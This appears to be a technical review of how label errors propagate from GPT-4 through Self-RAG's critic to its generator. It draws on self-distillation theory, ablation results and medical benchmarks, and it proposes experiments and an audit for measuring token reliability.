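In an invented example, a critic labels 1,000 sentence-passage pairs in which the passage doesn't support the sentence. For simplicity, the critic has only two labels, "supported" and "no support". In 200 of the pairs, the sentence and passage share many words. One version of the critic gets 200 labels wrong at random, and another gets 200 wrong because the shared words mislead it.

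| | Random errors | Errors that follow shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, many shared words (200 sentences) | 40 | 160 |
| Wrong labels, few shared words (800 sentences) | 160 | 40 |
| Learned probability of "supported", many shared words | 20% | 80% |
| Learned probability of "supported", few shared words | 20% | 5% |
| Mistakes if the generator writes its likeliest label | 0 | 200 |

Both critics are 80% accurate on these sentences. A generator trained on the first critic's labels can label every sentence correctly, but one trained on the second critic's labels gives the label "supported" to all 200 sentences with many shared words, including the 40 that this critic labelled correctly.

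When most of the labels on a kind of sentence are wrong, more data only reinforces the critic's rule in the generator. If 80% of the labels are wrong, the majority label is wrong 94% of the time among five examples and more than 99.9% of the time among 25.

For this purpose, an error is random if the generator can't predict it from the text it sees. For IsRel and IsSup, the generator sees the same question and passage as the critic did, plus the sentence for IsSup, so it can learn any rule the critic applied to that text. For Retrieve, it sees less than the critic did. The critic read the whole response before its first Retrieve decision and a retrieved passage before its second, but the generator must write the token before it has either. If odd wording in a response misled the critic, the generator can't connect the mistake with the wording, so it will tend to average the mistake with the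 labels on similar questions. Retrieve errors may therefore be less likely to pass to the generator intact, though nobody has tested this.

### When a student corrects its teacher

Research on self-distillation gives some reason to think that a student can do better than the model that labelled its data. In self-distillation, a model learns from a set of labels, and a second model with the same architecture learns from the first one's predictions. In Self-RAG, GPT-4's labels correspond to the original noisy labels, the critic to the first model and the generator to the second.

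Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, analysed a simple classifier with two equally common classes and the same share of randomly flipped labels in each. They found that when few labels are wrong, the first model classifies everything correctly and needs no student. When too many are wrong, both models repeat every flipped label. In between, the first model repeats them all, but the student gets everything right. For one setting of the model, they proved that this happens when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are wrong. The range their formula guarantees never starts below 36%, but their computed examples show that the actual range is wider.

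As in Lang and colleagues' study, similar items with correct labels make the correction possible. The first model might give the wrong label a probability of 60% instead of 100%. The student trains on that weaker target, and the similar items lower its probability for the wrong label further, to below one half.

This gain depends on the student receiving the first model's probabilities. In the middle regime, the first model's most likely label for each training item is the label it was trained on, right or wrong. A student that received only those labels would train on the original noisy data and gain nothing. Self-RAG's generator receives only labels.

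Training on a model's predicted labels, without its probabilities, can still help if the first model hasn't fitted every mistake. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, studied a linear classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points and repeatedly learns from its own predictions. With 40% of the labels flipped and at least ten times as many examples as input dimensions, three rounds of this training brought its error close to that of a classifier trained on clean labels. The improvement was largest with a moderate amount of data. With little data, the first model's predictions were too poor to correct much, and with a great deal, the first model was already good. In the noisier settings with more data, predicted labels worked nearly as well as probabilities.

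Takanami and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of cats and dogs, again with 40% of the labels flipped. One round gave a gain of about 5% at moderate data sizes and almost none at the largest. These are best-case results, because they chose the training settings that minimised the error against the correct labels, which Self-RAG's developers didn't have. Under some conditions, too many rounds left the classifier no better than chance.

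Another of their results is relevant to Self-RAG's corpus, where favourable labels probably outnumber unfavourable ones. When one class was more common than the other, the classifier became harder to correct because its bias toward one class grew too strong relative to what it had learned about telling the classes apart. In bad cases, it puts nearly everything in one class.

### A condition on the confusion matrix

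Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, extended the theory to more than two classes. (This is not the Jeong who led the Self-BioRAG work.) Let Cᵢⱼ be the share of items of class i that carry label j, and let t be the number of models trained so far, counting the first. A number ρ, greater than 1, expresses how much more items of the same class have in common than items of different classes. The t-th model then classifies everything correctly if, for every class i and every wrong label j,

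$$C_{ii} > C_{ij} + \frac{1}{\rho^{t}-1}$$

The right label must be more common than any single wrong one, and the required margin shrinks with each round. If ρ were 2, it would be 33 percentage points for the second model and 14 for the third. Each round gives less weight to an item's own label and more to the average label of its class. But each round also blurs the differences between classes, and after too many rounds the model gives every class the same probability.

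On real photographs, the effect was much smaller than the theorem might suggest. With 80% of the labels wrong in a set of 100 classes, accuracy rose from 42.7% for the first model to 45.3% for the fourth. (Training on the two likeliest labels did better, at 47.5%.)

The condition applies to each class separately, so good overall accuracy isn't enough to meet it. GPT-4o's labels in the TREC comparison, for example, fail it however many rounds there are, because "partial support" was the model's most common label for sentences that the judges considered unsupported. A student that averaged these labels perfectly would learn to write "partial support" for such sentences. Self-RAG's teacher was a different model, so its labels may still meet the condition.

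### How far the theory applies

These results all depend on errors falling at random within a class. A critic that accepts any passage about the right person breaks that assumption, because the neighbouring examples that should correct a mistake have the same mistake.

The theory also assumes that both models train on the same items and that their errors come from wrong labels in that shared set, whereas Self-RAG's critic trained on about 47,000 seed labels and then labelled a much larger corpus. If GPT-4 mislabelled one seed item by chance, the critic might repeat the mistake on that item but would be unlikely to make it across the rest of the corpus. The critic's mistakes on new items come from the rules it learned and the limits of its ability. The theory also deals with simple classifiers with fixed input features, while Self-RAG trained whole language models to write text and labels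 together.

The chain is therefore best suited to removing GPT-4's sampling noise, and the critic should remove most of it before the generator starts training. The critic's agreement scores showed that there was little such noise in the labels for Retrieve and IsSup.

### One sampled label per item

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, separate a teacher's noise from its bias in a simple setting. Their student is a linear regression, which predicts a number, and it learns from a teacher that adds random noise to every answer. In simplified notation, the student's expected squared error against the correct answers is

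$$B + \sigma^2 V + \eta^2$$

Here B is the squared error of the teacher's answers without noise, σ² is the variance of the noise, and η² is the randomness in the correct answers. V depends on the training data and generally shrinks as the student gets more examples. More data therefore reduces the damage from noise but doesn't change B, so even a student with unlimited data would inherit all of its teacher's bias.

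If Asai and colleagues had sampled GPT-4's seed labels a second time, they would have got somewhat different labels, and so a different critic and generator. Cui and Pei prove that, in linear regression, the variance between students trained on separate samples of a teacher's labels grows in proportion to the teacher's noise. When they tested this on house prices, with 1,000 students at each noise level, the variance grew roughly linearly. With small neural networks, it grew faster than linearly.

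Cui and Pei also trained ten copies of DistilGPT2, a small language model, on answers that its larger relative GPT-2 had written to biomedical questions. Raising GPT-2's temperature hardly changed the variance between the students. Cui and Pei call linear growth a rule that persists across model families, but their experiments support it only for linear regression. The language-model experiment is the closest of theirs to Self-RAG, and it suggests that another draw of seed labels might not have changed the generator much. But the models were small and wrote free-form answers, and Asai and colleagues report only one set of seed labels and one critic, so the variation in their chain is unknown.

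The students in this test also produced a narrower range of answers than their teacher. Each had seen only one sampled answer per question, so it had little chance to learn how much the teacher's answers varied. But a reflection token has at most five values, which recur across the corpus, so the generator can learn from similar items how often the critic uses each one.

The critic's uncertainty can still be lost before the generator is trained. Suppose the critic gives "relevant" a probability of 70% on a certain kind of passage. If it samples its labels, about 70% of these passages will be labelled "relevant", and the generator can learn that frequency. If it always writes its most likely label, all of them will be labelled "relevant", and the generator will learn a probability near 100%. This moves probabilities away from the middle, the opposite of what random flipping does. Labels chosen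 this way also contain no fresh sampling noise, so a generator that sees the same text as the critic could in principle learn to reproduce every one of them. The Self-RAG paper doesn't state which method the critic used.

### Three passes over fixed labels

Training for longer might make a student copy more of its teacher's mistakes. Tiapkin and colleagues tested this with a chain of three language models that resembles Self-RAG's. The first model, which had three billion parameters, defined the correct answers. The second, the teacher, learned from the first model's answers, and the third, the student, learned from the teacher. The researchers could therefore measure how far the student was from both the first model and its teacher.

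Tiapkin and colleagues trained a student model for 50 passes over a fixed set of its teacher's answers. At first the student moved closer to both the teacher and the model that represented the truth. Later it kept moving closer to the teacher but further from the truth, which they call teacher hacking. This happened on new prompts as well as on the training data, so it isn't ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well only on examples it has seen. A test of agreement with the teacher would have shown steady progress while the student was getting worse.

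The effect did not appear with one to three passes. Asai and colleagues trained all their models for three, so training probably ended before this kind of decline began. The generator could still have learned the critic's errors. Tiapkin and colleagues found only that a few passes didn't take the student further from the truth, and a student can inherit its teacher's bias well before such a decline begins.

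The decline was also more pronounced when Tiapkin and colleagues made the data less varied, using fewer prompts and more answers to each while keeping the total the same. Self-RAG's corpus draws on eleven datasets, which should help. But Tiapkin and colleagues tested summaries, translations and other free text, and their student saw the teacher's probabilities for every word. With a single label per judgement, the limit on safe training could be higher or lower than three passes.

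### Two models from the same weights

The critic and the smaller generator both began as Llama 2-7B, so they started with the same internal representations of text. If Llama 2 represents two passages about different seasons of a series in nearly the same way, both models will have trouble telling them apart, and the generator will have little basis for treating the critic's mistakes as exceptions.

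Starting weights can strongly affect what a student learns. When Cui and Pei made small random changes to DistilGPT2's weights before training, the students agreed less with their teacher and differed more from one another. This result doesn't show that a shared starting point increases inherited error.

The most encouraging evidence that students can overcome labelling errors comes from cases where the student knows much more than its labeller. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones, for example GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. The students usually became more accurate than their labellers, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. Lang and colleagues later theorised that such gains come from students that can't easily fit their teacher's mistakes. A student with the same representations as its teacher has no such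 obstacle, at least at the start of training, because it can draw the same distinctions. Self-RAG's 7B generator is no larger than its critic, and the larger generator has less than twice as many parameters as the critic.

Cloud and colleagues found a stranger effect of shared weights in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the same trait, even though the numbers had no visible connection with it. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. In another experiment, a student learned to classify handwritten digits without training on any digit images or on the teacher's scores for the digit classes. The researchers concluded that filtering the data may not stop this transmission, because the signal lies in subtle statistical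 patterns.

Self-RAG's critic has much less capacity to pass on a hidden signal. It doesn't write the responses in the corpus, and it makes each judgement by choosing from a set of two to five labels. An IsRel label carries at most one bit of information and an IsUse label at most 2.3 bits. The corpus contains at least 290,000 labels, so some transmission is conceivable, but the generator can learn a habit of mislabelling directly from the labels, without any hidden signal.

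Asai and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the effect of the shared starting point. They also trained a critic from another model family, FLAN-3B, but annotated the corpus with only the Llama 2 critic. Training one generator on each critic's labels would have been a first step, although the comparison would have had to account for the critics' difference in accuracy, especially on IsSup.

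## How reliable are the finished generator's tokens, and what do their errors do?

Asai and colleagues had annotators examine 50 samples of Self-RAG's output. Some were answers to PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things, and the rest were short biographies. The annotators judged whether the generator's IsRel and IsSup tokens matched their own assessment, whether each output was plausible, and whether its passage contained enough evidence to verify it.

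| | PopQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| IsRel token matches the annotators' view | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| IsSup token matches the annotators' view | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Output is plausible and supported | 92.5% | 70.0% |

The paper doesn't give the number of judgements behind each figure. Fifty single judgements can produce only even percentages, so 95% and 85% must have been calculated some other way. Even with 50 items per task, the 95% confidence interval for IsSup on biographies would run from 73% to 92%. That is too wide to show whether the generator is better or worse at IsSup than GPT-4, which agreed with the authors on 18 of 20 other items. The annotators presumably also saw each token before judging it, which may have raised agreement, as in the TREC study.

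The last row excludes every output that the generator marked "irrelevant" or "no support". The 70% therefore applies only to biographies that passed the generator's own check, and the paper doesn't report how many failed.

One of the printed examples helps explain how the IsSup tokens can score 85% when only 70% of the biographies are supported. The first sentence of a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov repeats its passage and has the token "fully supported". The next two sentences state that he was born in Moscow and is president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. The passage contains neither claim, but both sentences follow the Retrieve token "continue" and have no IsSup token. The annotators called the output only partially supported but the tokens correct, so a count of wrong tokens does not include this kind of failure.

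In another example, the generator produced two wrong tokens. It was asked who wrote *The Lie* and received a passage about *Lying*, a book by Sam Harris. It marked the passage "relevant", named Harris as the author and marked the answer "fully supported". A third example, which Asai and colleagues present as a success, seems to contain a similar mistake. The generator wrote that Constantine's decree of AD 321 made Sunday the seventh day of the week, and marked this "fully supported". The passage mentions the decree and the day of rest, but not Sunday's place in the week. In all three cases, the passage shares names or key words with the unsupported claim. The generator can also catch its own unsupported claims. It wrote that a banker had been chief executive since 2010, but marked this as contradictory because the passage recorded his departure in 2015.

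The annotators checked no Retrieve or IsUse tokens, and they saw only outputs that the system had selected for their favourable tokens. The check therefore mostly measures how often a favourable token is right, and gives little evidence of how often the generator rejects a good passage.

### How the tokens choose an answer

By default, the system drafts a sentence from each of five passages and scores every draft as follows, where yₜ is the draft, d is the passage, x is the user's input and y₍<ₜ₎ is the text so far.

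$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + 1.0\, s_{\text{IsRel}} + 1.0\, s_{\text{IsSup}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{IsUse}}$$

The three critique scores come from the generator's probabilities for each token type, rescaled so that the values of that type add up to 1:

$$s_{\text{IsRel}} = P(\text{relevant})$$

$$s_{\text{IsSup}} = P(\text{fully}) + 0.5\,P(\text{partially})$$

$$s_{\text{IsUse}} = -P(1) - 0.5\,P(2) + 0.5\,P(4) + P(5)$$

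The system keeps the two best drafts, continues both, and returns the best complete answer. A badly chosen sentence can affect later ones because it becomes part of both the text the generator continues and the next search query.

IsRel and IsSup can each add up to 1 to a draft's score, and IsUse can add or subtract up to 0.5. The score's first term, as printed, is the probability of the whole sentence, which is often much smaller. For example, a sentence of 20 words with a probability of 80% each has a probability of about 1%. Unless the software adjusts for length, the critique scores decide most comparisons between long drafts.

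The choice of passage matters even more because the generator relies heavily on the selected passage. In two question sets, only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15% to 20% for the other models that Asai and colleagues tested.

### What random errors do to the ranking

If 20% of the IsRel labels in the corpus are random flips, a generator that learns the label frequencies turns a true probability p into 0.2 + 0.6p, by the flip-rate formula. A passage with a higher p still gets a higher IsRel score, but the gap between any two passages shrinks to 60% of its size. The gaps on other terms may not shrink as much.

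For example, passage A might have a true IsRel score of 0.95 and an IsSup score of 0.60, while passage B has 0.65 and 0.80, with the remaining terms equal. With clean labels, A ranks higher, by 1.55 to 1.45. With noisy IsRel labels, A's IsRel score falls to 0.77 and B's to 0.59, so B ranks higher, by 1.39 to 1.37.

If a token type has k values and the errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, the gaps shrink by the factor

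$$1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,e$$

where e is the error rate. As an illustration, suppose that all the critic's disagreements with GPT-4 were random errors of this kind. The factors would be 0.60 for IsRel, 0.90 for IsSup and 0.67 for IsUse. The weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 would then act like 0.60, 0.90 and 0.33, so support would count half as much again as relevance although the developers had set them equal. The real disagreements aren't spread so evenly, since many on IsUse are between 4 and 5.

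### What random errors do to the threshold

Random errors have a more direct effect on retrieval, because the system compares the Retrieve probability with a fixed number. In most of Asai and colleagues' experiments, it searches if

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})} > 0.2$$

If a fraction e of the "yes" and "no" labels are flipped at random, the learned probability exceeds 0.2 when the true probability exceeds (0.2 − e)/(1 − 2e).

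| Flip rate | Lowest probability the generator can learn | True probability above which it searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 15% | 7% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% |

If 20% of Retrieve labels were flipped at random, even a query with a 1% chance of needing a passage would trigger a search, so the system would retrieve on practically every query. The critic disagreed with GPT-4 on only 6.2% of Retrieve labels. If those disagreements were all random flips, they would lower the effective retrieval threshold only slightly, from 20% to about 16%.

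The experiments suggest a different problem with Retrieve. The generator seems to write "yes" too rarely. Asai and colleagues tested a version of the 7B model, trained on 50,000 examples, that searched only when it wrote the "yes" token. Its accuracy on PopQA was 28.3%, compared with 45.5% using the 0.2 threshold and 24.7% with no retrieval at all. Searching only after a "yes" gave about a sixth of the improvement that the threshold gave. If the benefit of searching was spread evenly over the questions, the generator wrote "yes" for roughly one in six, although nearly all the questions concern things a small model is unlikely to know.

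The low threshold hides this fault from users. The cause of the fault is unclear. The critic may have labelled too many training examples "no", and the rule requiring it to decide twice in favour of retrieval would have added more. Alternatively, the generator may have learned to favour "no" from correct labels, because most of the corpus consists of general instructions, many of which need no passage. On PubHealth, a set of health claims to verify, the same changes moved accuracy by less than one point, so wrong Retrieve tokens did almost no damage there.

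### How a systematic error reverses the ranking

In the next example, a generator has to choose between passage A, which is about the right book, and passage B, which is about another book with a similar title. The scores are invented. Usefulness and text probability together add 0.6 to each draft's score.

| | A: IsRel | A: IsSup | A: total | B: IsRel | B: IsSup | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
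| Correct scores | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 20% random errors on both tokens | 0.74 | 0.71 | 2.05 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.27 |
| Learned rule: similar title counts as a match | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.45 |

Random errors shrink A's lead from 1.20 to 0.78, but A still wins. Under the learned rule, the same misleading feature inflates two of B's scores, so adding them offers little protection. The system gives the user an answer about the wrong book, marked "relevant" and "fully supported".

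More candidates can make this worse. The system picks the highest-scoring of five passages, so a passage that the generator overrates is more likely to be used than one it rates correctly. A stricter setting that discards every draft marked "no support" wouldn't catch the error either. It would keep the bad draft and remove good ones that the generator had wrongly given that mark.

### What the ablations measure

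Asai and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time from the version trained on 50,000 examples. The ASQA column gives the correctness of long answers to 150 ambiguous questions.

| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained without the critic | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| Always uses only the top passage | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
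| No IsSup score in the ranking | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

The version without the critic scored lower on all three tasks, and by 14 points on ASQA. But besides lacking the tokens, its training examples all contained the retriever's top passage, whether or not it was needed. In the full version, the critic decided where to insert passages and helped choose them. The gap in scores therefore reflects the combined effect of the labels, the choice of training text and the use of tokens during ranking.

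Even a clean comparison wouldn't show that the labels are accurate, because inaccurate labels can help too. Suppose a system has to choose between one good and one bad passage, and a labeller judges each correctly with probability a. The system takes the passage labelled "relevant" and tosses a coin if both get the same label. It then picks the good passage with probability

$$a^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2a(1-a) = a$$

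A labeller that is wrong 30% of the time raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. Comparing the results with those obtained without a critic shows that the labels contain some useful information. Asai and colleagues report no comparison with a more accurate critic, which would show how much the labelling errors reduce performance.

Removing the IsSup score lowered results by 1.4 points on PopQA and 1.5 on ASQA, the latter equal to about two of the 150 questions. These losses may be small because correct support scores add little once the system knows which passages are relevant, in which case errors in them do little harm. Or accurate scores could add a great deal, and errors have already removed most of their value. There is some evidence that the IsSup token tracks support, since giving it a higher weight made the citations in ASQA answers more precise, though it also made the text less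 fluent.

Asai and colleagues also trained the 7B generator on random subsets of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 examples and compared the results with those from the full corpus of about 150,000. Performance generally rose with more data, especially on PopQA and in ASQA's citation precision. Between 50,000 examples and the full corpus, the PopQA score rose from 45.5% to 54.9%, while the PubHealth score fell slightly, from 73.5% to 72.4%.

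We would expect this if more examples averaged out random labelling errors. It is equally compatible with the generator learning the critic's systematic errors more thoroughly, as long as the benefit of extra training in reading passages and answering questions outweighed the harm from those errors. The curves track answers and citations, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Measuring token accuracy against human labels at each data size would have done so.

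### On medical questions

Self-RAG did worse than plain Llama 2 when Jeong and colleagues tested both on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. All the models in the table have seven billion parameters.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU-Med | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no retrieval | 35.2 | 36.3 | 46.3 | 39.3 |
| Llama 2 with retrieval | 36.2 | 38.3 | 47.7 | 40.7 |
| Self-RAG | 31.2 | 36.5 | 45.7 | 37.8 |
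| Self-BioRAG | 43.6 | 42.1 | 53.9 | 46.5 |

The models differed in too many ways for this comparison to show whether token errors lowered Self-RAG's scores. Self-RAG's critic had agreed with GPT-4 much less often about Retrieve and IsSup on biomedical text, but that critic doesn't run when Self-RAG answers questions. Self-RAG also searched Wikipedia with a general retriever, while Self-BioRAG and the Llama 2 version with retrieval used medical collections and a medical retriever. Fine-tuning on general instructions may also have weakened Self-RAG's medical knowledge or its handling of this question format. Nearly all of its deficit against plain Llama 2 comes from MedQA.

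Jeong and colleagues then took Self-BioRAG apart, removing one component after another without putting any back.

| Component removed | Average afterwards | Loss at this step | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection tokens | 45.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Medical text collections | 43.6 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Medical retriever | 42.1 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Medical instructions | 39.2 | 2.9 | 7.3 |

Removing the medical instructions made the largest difference, 2.9 points. The 7.3 points in the paper's last row are the combined loss from all four removals. The medical instructions trained both the critic and the generator, so removing them affects both the labels and the generator's medical knowledge. The 1.3 points for reflection tokens measure the benefit of the tokens with their errors included. They don't measure how much better the system would have been with correct tokens.

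A comparison of retrieval policies comes closer to testing a single token. Self-BioRAG used the same 0.2 threshold as Self-RAG and retrieved documents for only 8% to 12% of the questions.

| Policy | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU-Med | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 39.7 | 41.9 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| Always search | 40.1 | 47.2 | 51.3 | 46.2 |
| Search when the Retrieve probability passes 0.2 | 43.6 | 42.1 | 53.9 | 46.5 |

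Jeong and colleagues recommend the adaptive policy, but its average lead over always searching is only 0.3 points, and that average includes opposite results on MedQA and MedMCQA. On MedQA, the adaptive policy beat both always searching and never searching by more than three points, so the generator seems to have picked questions where a search helped. On MedMCQA, always searching scored 5.3 points higher than never searching, while the adaptive policy scored only 0.2 points higher. The generator did not search on almost all the questions where evidence would have helped, much as Self-RAG did on PopQA under the strict rule.

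The low search rate also implies that the labelling errors that reached the generator were fewer than the critic's score suggests, followed a pattern, or leaned towards "no". Jeong and colleagues' 7B critic disagreed with GPT-4 on 27% of Retrieve labels. If it had flipped "yes" and "no" at random and at equal rates, a generator that learned the label frequencies would have given "yes" a probability of at least 27% on every question, and would have searched every time. The actual probability was 20% or less on about nine questions in ten. There may have been fewer errors because the team had removed malformed labels. The generator also started from Self-RAG's weights and may have kept some of its earlier habits.

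### Evaluations since 2025

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a 2026 survey, describes Self-RAG as an early step towards systems in which the model also decides how to search. Recent comparisons tend to use it as a baseline and score its answers. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) tested it on rare facts, such as where a little-known person studied. Self-RAG 7B gave exactly the right answer 54.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for their own pipeline, which used a chat version of Llama 2-7B that they hadn't fine-tuned.

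A pipeline without reflection tokens can thus do better than one with them. But the 4.4-point gap doesn't measure token error, because Alam and colleagues expanded the search with paraphrases and had GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, summarise the passages before Llama 2 read them.

Researchers have directly scored the decision to search in other methods. *DeepRAG* (2025) includes results for DRAGIN, which searches when the model gives its own words low probabilities (*Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?*, 2025). DRAGIN's decisions were 71% accurate on one set of questions. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on questions that needed a search and on those that didn't, was 49.5%, no better than chance. Plain accuracy could similarly overstate the Retrieve token's reliability.

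Signals like DRAGIN's need no teacher or critic. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an analysis of 35 methods for deciding when to retrieve, in which simple estimates of the model's uncertainty often matched or beat more complex pipelines. A Retrieve token trained on labels has to outperform such an estimate to justify the errors those labels introduce.

### The missing experiment

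No published experiment appears to have varied the error in reflection-token labels and retrained the generator each time. The closest is in *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023), where a critic comments on a generator's reasoning, for example that an equation contains the wrong operator, and the generator then revises its work. In that study, training a generator with an imperfect critic still helped.

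That result doesn't apply to Self-RAG, because the two generators learn from different targets. Paul and colleagues trained theirs to produce the correct reasoning step, with the critic's comment as part of the input. Even when a comment was wrong, the target was correct, so the generator could learn to give the comments less weight. In Self-RAG, the critic's label is part of the target.

An experiment to fill the gap could start from the corpus that Asai and colleagues released. Researchers would change a known share of the labels, say 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and train a generator on each version. They would change labels at random in one series and change the same number by a rule in another, such as marking a sentence "fully supported" whenever it shares a name with its passage. Several training runs per version would show how much the results vary by chance. Using the 50,000-example subset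 would limit the computation, and the original training needed only four A100 processors.

Labels also determine which passages enter the corpus, so the experiment needs two versions. The first keeps the passages fixed and changes only the tokens, which isolates what the generator learns from wrong labels. The second also uses the altered labels to select the passages, as would happen in practice. The difference between the two results measures the damage done by selecting passages with wrong labels.

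The main outcome should be the generator's token accuracy against careful human labels, on passages retrieved without the answer in the query. Reliably telling 90% accuracy from 85% would take about 680 test items per generator if each had its own set, and probably fewer if all shared one set. If ten extra points of label error raise the generator's error by ten points, training passes the error on. A smaller rise means training removes some of it, and a larger rise means training adds to it. Answer accuracy should be a separate outcome, since a token can be wrong without changing which draft is selected.

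Adding errors to the corpus can't show how much the existing ones hurt performance, because the effect may not be linear. In at least one version of the corpus, people would therefore need to correct enough of the critic's labels to lower the error rate noticeably. Comparing a generator trained on that version with the original would give the first direct estimate of how much labelling errors reduce Self-RAG's performance.

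## How can the chain be audited and its errors reduced?

An audit would take fewer resources than the missing experiment because it doesn't require training a series of generators. People, the teacher, the critic and the generator would all label the same sample of items, and the auditor would compare their labels. Each published check of Self-RAG compared two labellers, and the checks used different items, so nobody can use them to trace a mistake from one stage to the next.

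### One sample for all three models

The auditor should draw half of the sample from the generator's training corpus and half from its real outputs. For the second half, the retriever must search without using the answer. The sample should also include drafts that the system rejected, because it keeps the drafts with favourable tokens. Two people label each item without seeing any model's label, and a third settles their disagreements. Their instructions must not repeat the faulty worked examples that GPT-4 received. The auditor then builds a confusion matrix for each model and token type in each half of the sample.

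The matrices show how often each model is wrong and in which direction. The auditor also has to follow individual items to find out where the mistakes began. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 items.

| Teacher | Critic | Generator | Items | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 825 | No mistake |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 50 | Teacher's mistake reached the generator |
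| right | wrong | wrong | 40 | Critic's mistake reached the generator |
| right | right | wrong | 20 | Generator's own mistake |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5 | Critic corrected the teacher, but the generator still erred |
| wrong | right | right | 25 | Critic corrected the teacher |
| wrong | wrong | right | 20 | Generator corrected a mistake from the teacher |
| right | wrong | right | 15 | Generator corrected a mistake from the critic |

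In this example, the error rate rises from 10% for the teacher to 12.5% for the critic, then falls to 11.5% for the generator. Of the generator's 115 mistakes, 50 originate with the teacher, 40 with the critic and 25 with the generator. Some of the 50 may be hard items that each model would have got wrong on its own. Training another critic from the same base model on human labels would help to identify these items, since that critic can't have copied GPT-4's mistakes.

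To estimate an accuracy of p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 385$$

items if p is 90% and d is three percentage points. That makes 1,540 items for the four token types, or 3,080 if the auditor wants this precision for the corpus and the real outputs separately.

A sample of 385 items is enough to measure each model's accuracy but too small to measure compounding. In the invented example, the critic's error rate is 2.5 points above the teacher's. With 385 items, the margin on that difference would be about 2.9 points, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the critic added no errors. The auditor would need about 1,060 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Rare labels also need larger samples. If one sentence in ten has no support, 385 sentences include only about 38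 of them, and the margin on the critic's error rate for that label could be as wide as 16 points. Sampling more of the items that the critic labelled "no support", and weighting them down afterwards, would narrow that margin.

For Self-RAG itself, an auditor can no longer use the original GPT-4 to label new items, but people could label a sample of the released seed items, for which GPT-4's labels are still available. The critic was trained on most of those items, so the auditor would have to retrain it without the sampled ones.

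The Retrieve token needs a different reference, because whether a search helps depends on what the generator can already answer without one. For this reason, Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-RAG* against relying on one language model to decide when another should search. The auditor can build this reference by running the generator with and without passages and recording whether the passages turned a wrong answer into a right one.

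### Showing people the model's label

Post-editing, in which people correct a model's labels, is faster than labelling from scratch, but seeing the model's label may sway their judgement. Thakur and colleagues used post-editing on 14 of their 36 topics. Judges who saw GPT-4o's label agreed with it on 72% of pairs, compared with 56% on the other 22 topics, where judges didn't see it. Kappa also rose, from 0.33 to about 0.57, so a different mix of labels doesn't explain the increase in agreement.

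The label may have drawn the judges' attention to details they would otherwise have missed. The 14 topics may also have been easier. Or the judges may have been anchoring, which means staying close to a suggested answer. The figures are some evidence of anchoring, because agreement rose most on "partial support", the vaguest label. Judges working without help chose it for 33% of the pairs to which GPT-4o had given it, while judges who saw the label kept it 59% of the time. Agreement rose only from 66% to 76% for "full support" and from 76% to 84% for "no support".

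Having judges correct GPT-4o's labels didn't reliably improve them either. Where judges had seen GPT-4o's label and changed it, the person who re-judged a sample of the disputes agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the judge 37%. If that person was right, post-editing made the labels about four points less accurate than GPT-4o's originals.

An auditor can measure anchoring by showing labels on a random subset of items and making a few of those labels deliberately wrong. Post-edited labels shouldn't serve as the reference in an audit, since they may contain the mistakes the audit is meant to find.

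### Repairs to the teacher's labels

Improving the prompt is the natural first step. Correct worked examples and clearer distinctions between grades can remove systematic errors caused by GPT-4's instructions, which repeated sampling can't remove.

Taking several samples per item and keeping the majority label removes only random error. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRITIC-R1*, used this method to train a critic that diagnoses mistakes in RAG answers. They sampled several critiques of each answer from a teacher model, found the most common verdict, and kept the best-scoring critique that reached it. The gain from voting can be tiny. When Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, had GPT-3.5 classify texts from six datasets, a vote over five samples raised its average accuracy from 74.8% to 74.9%.

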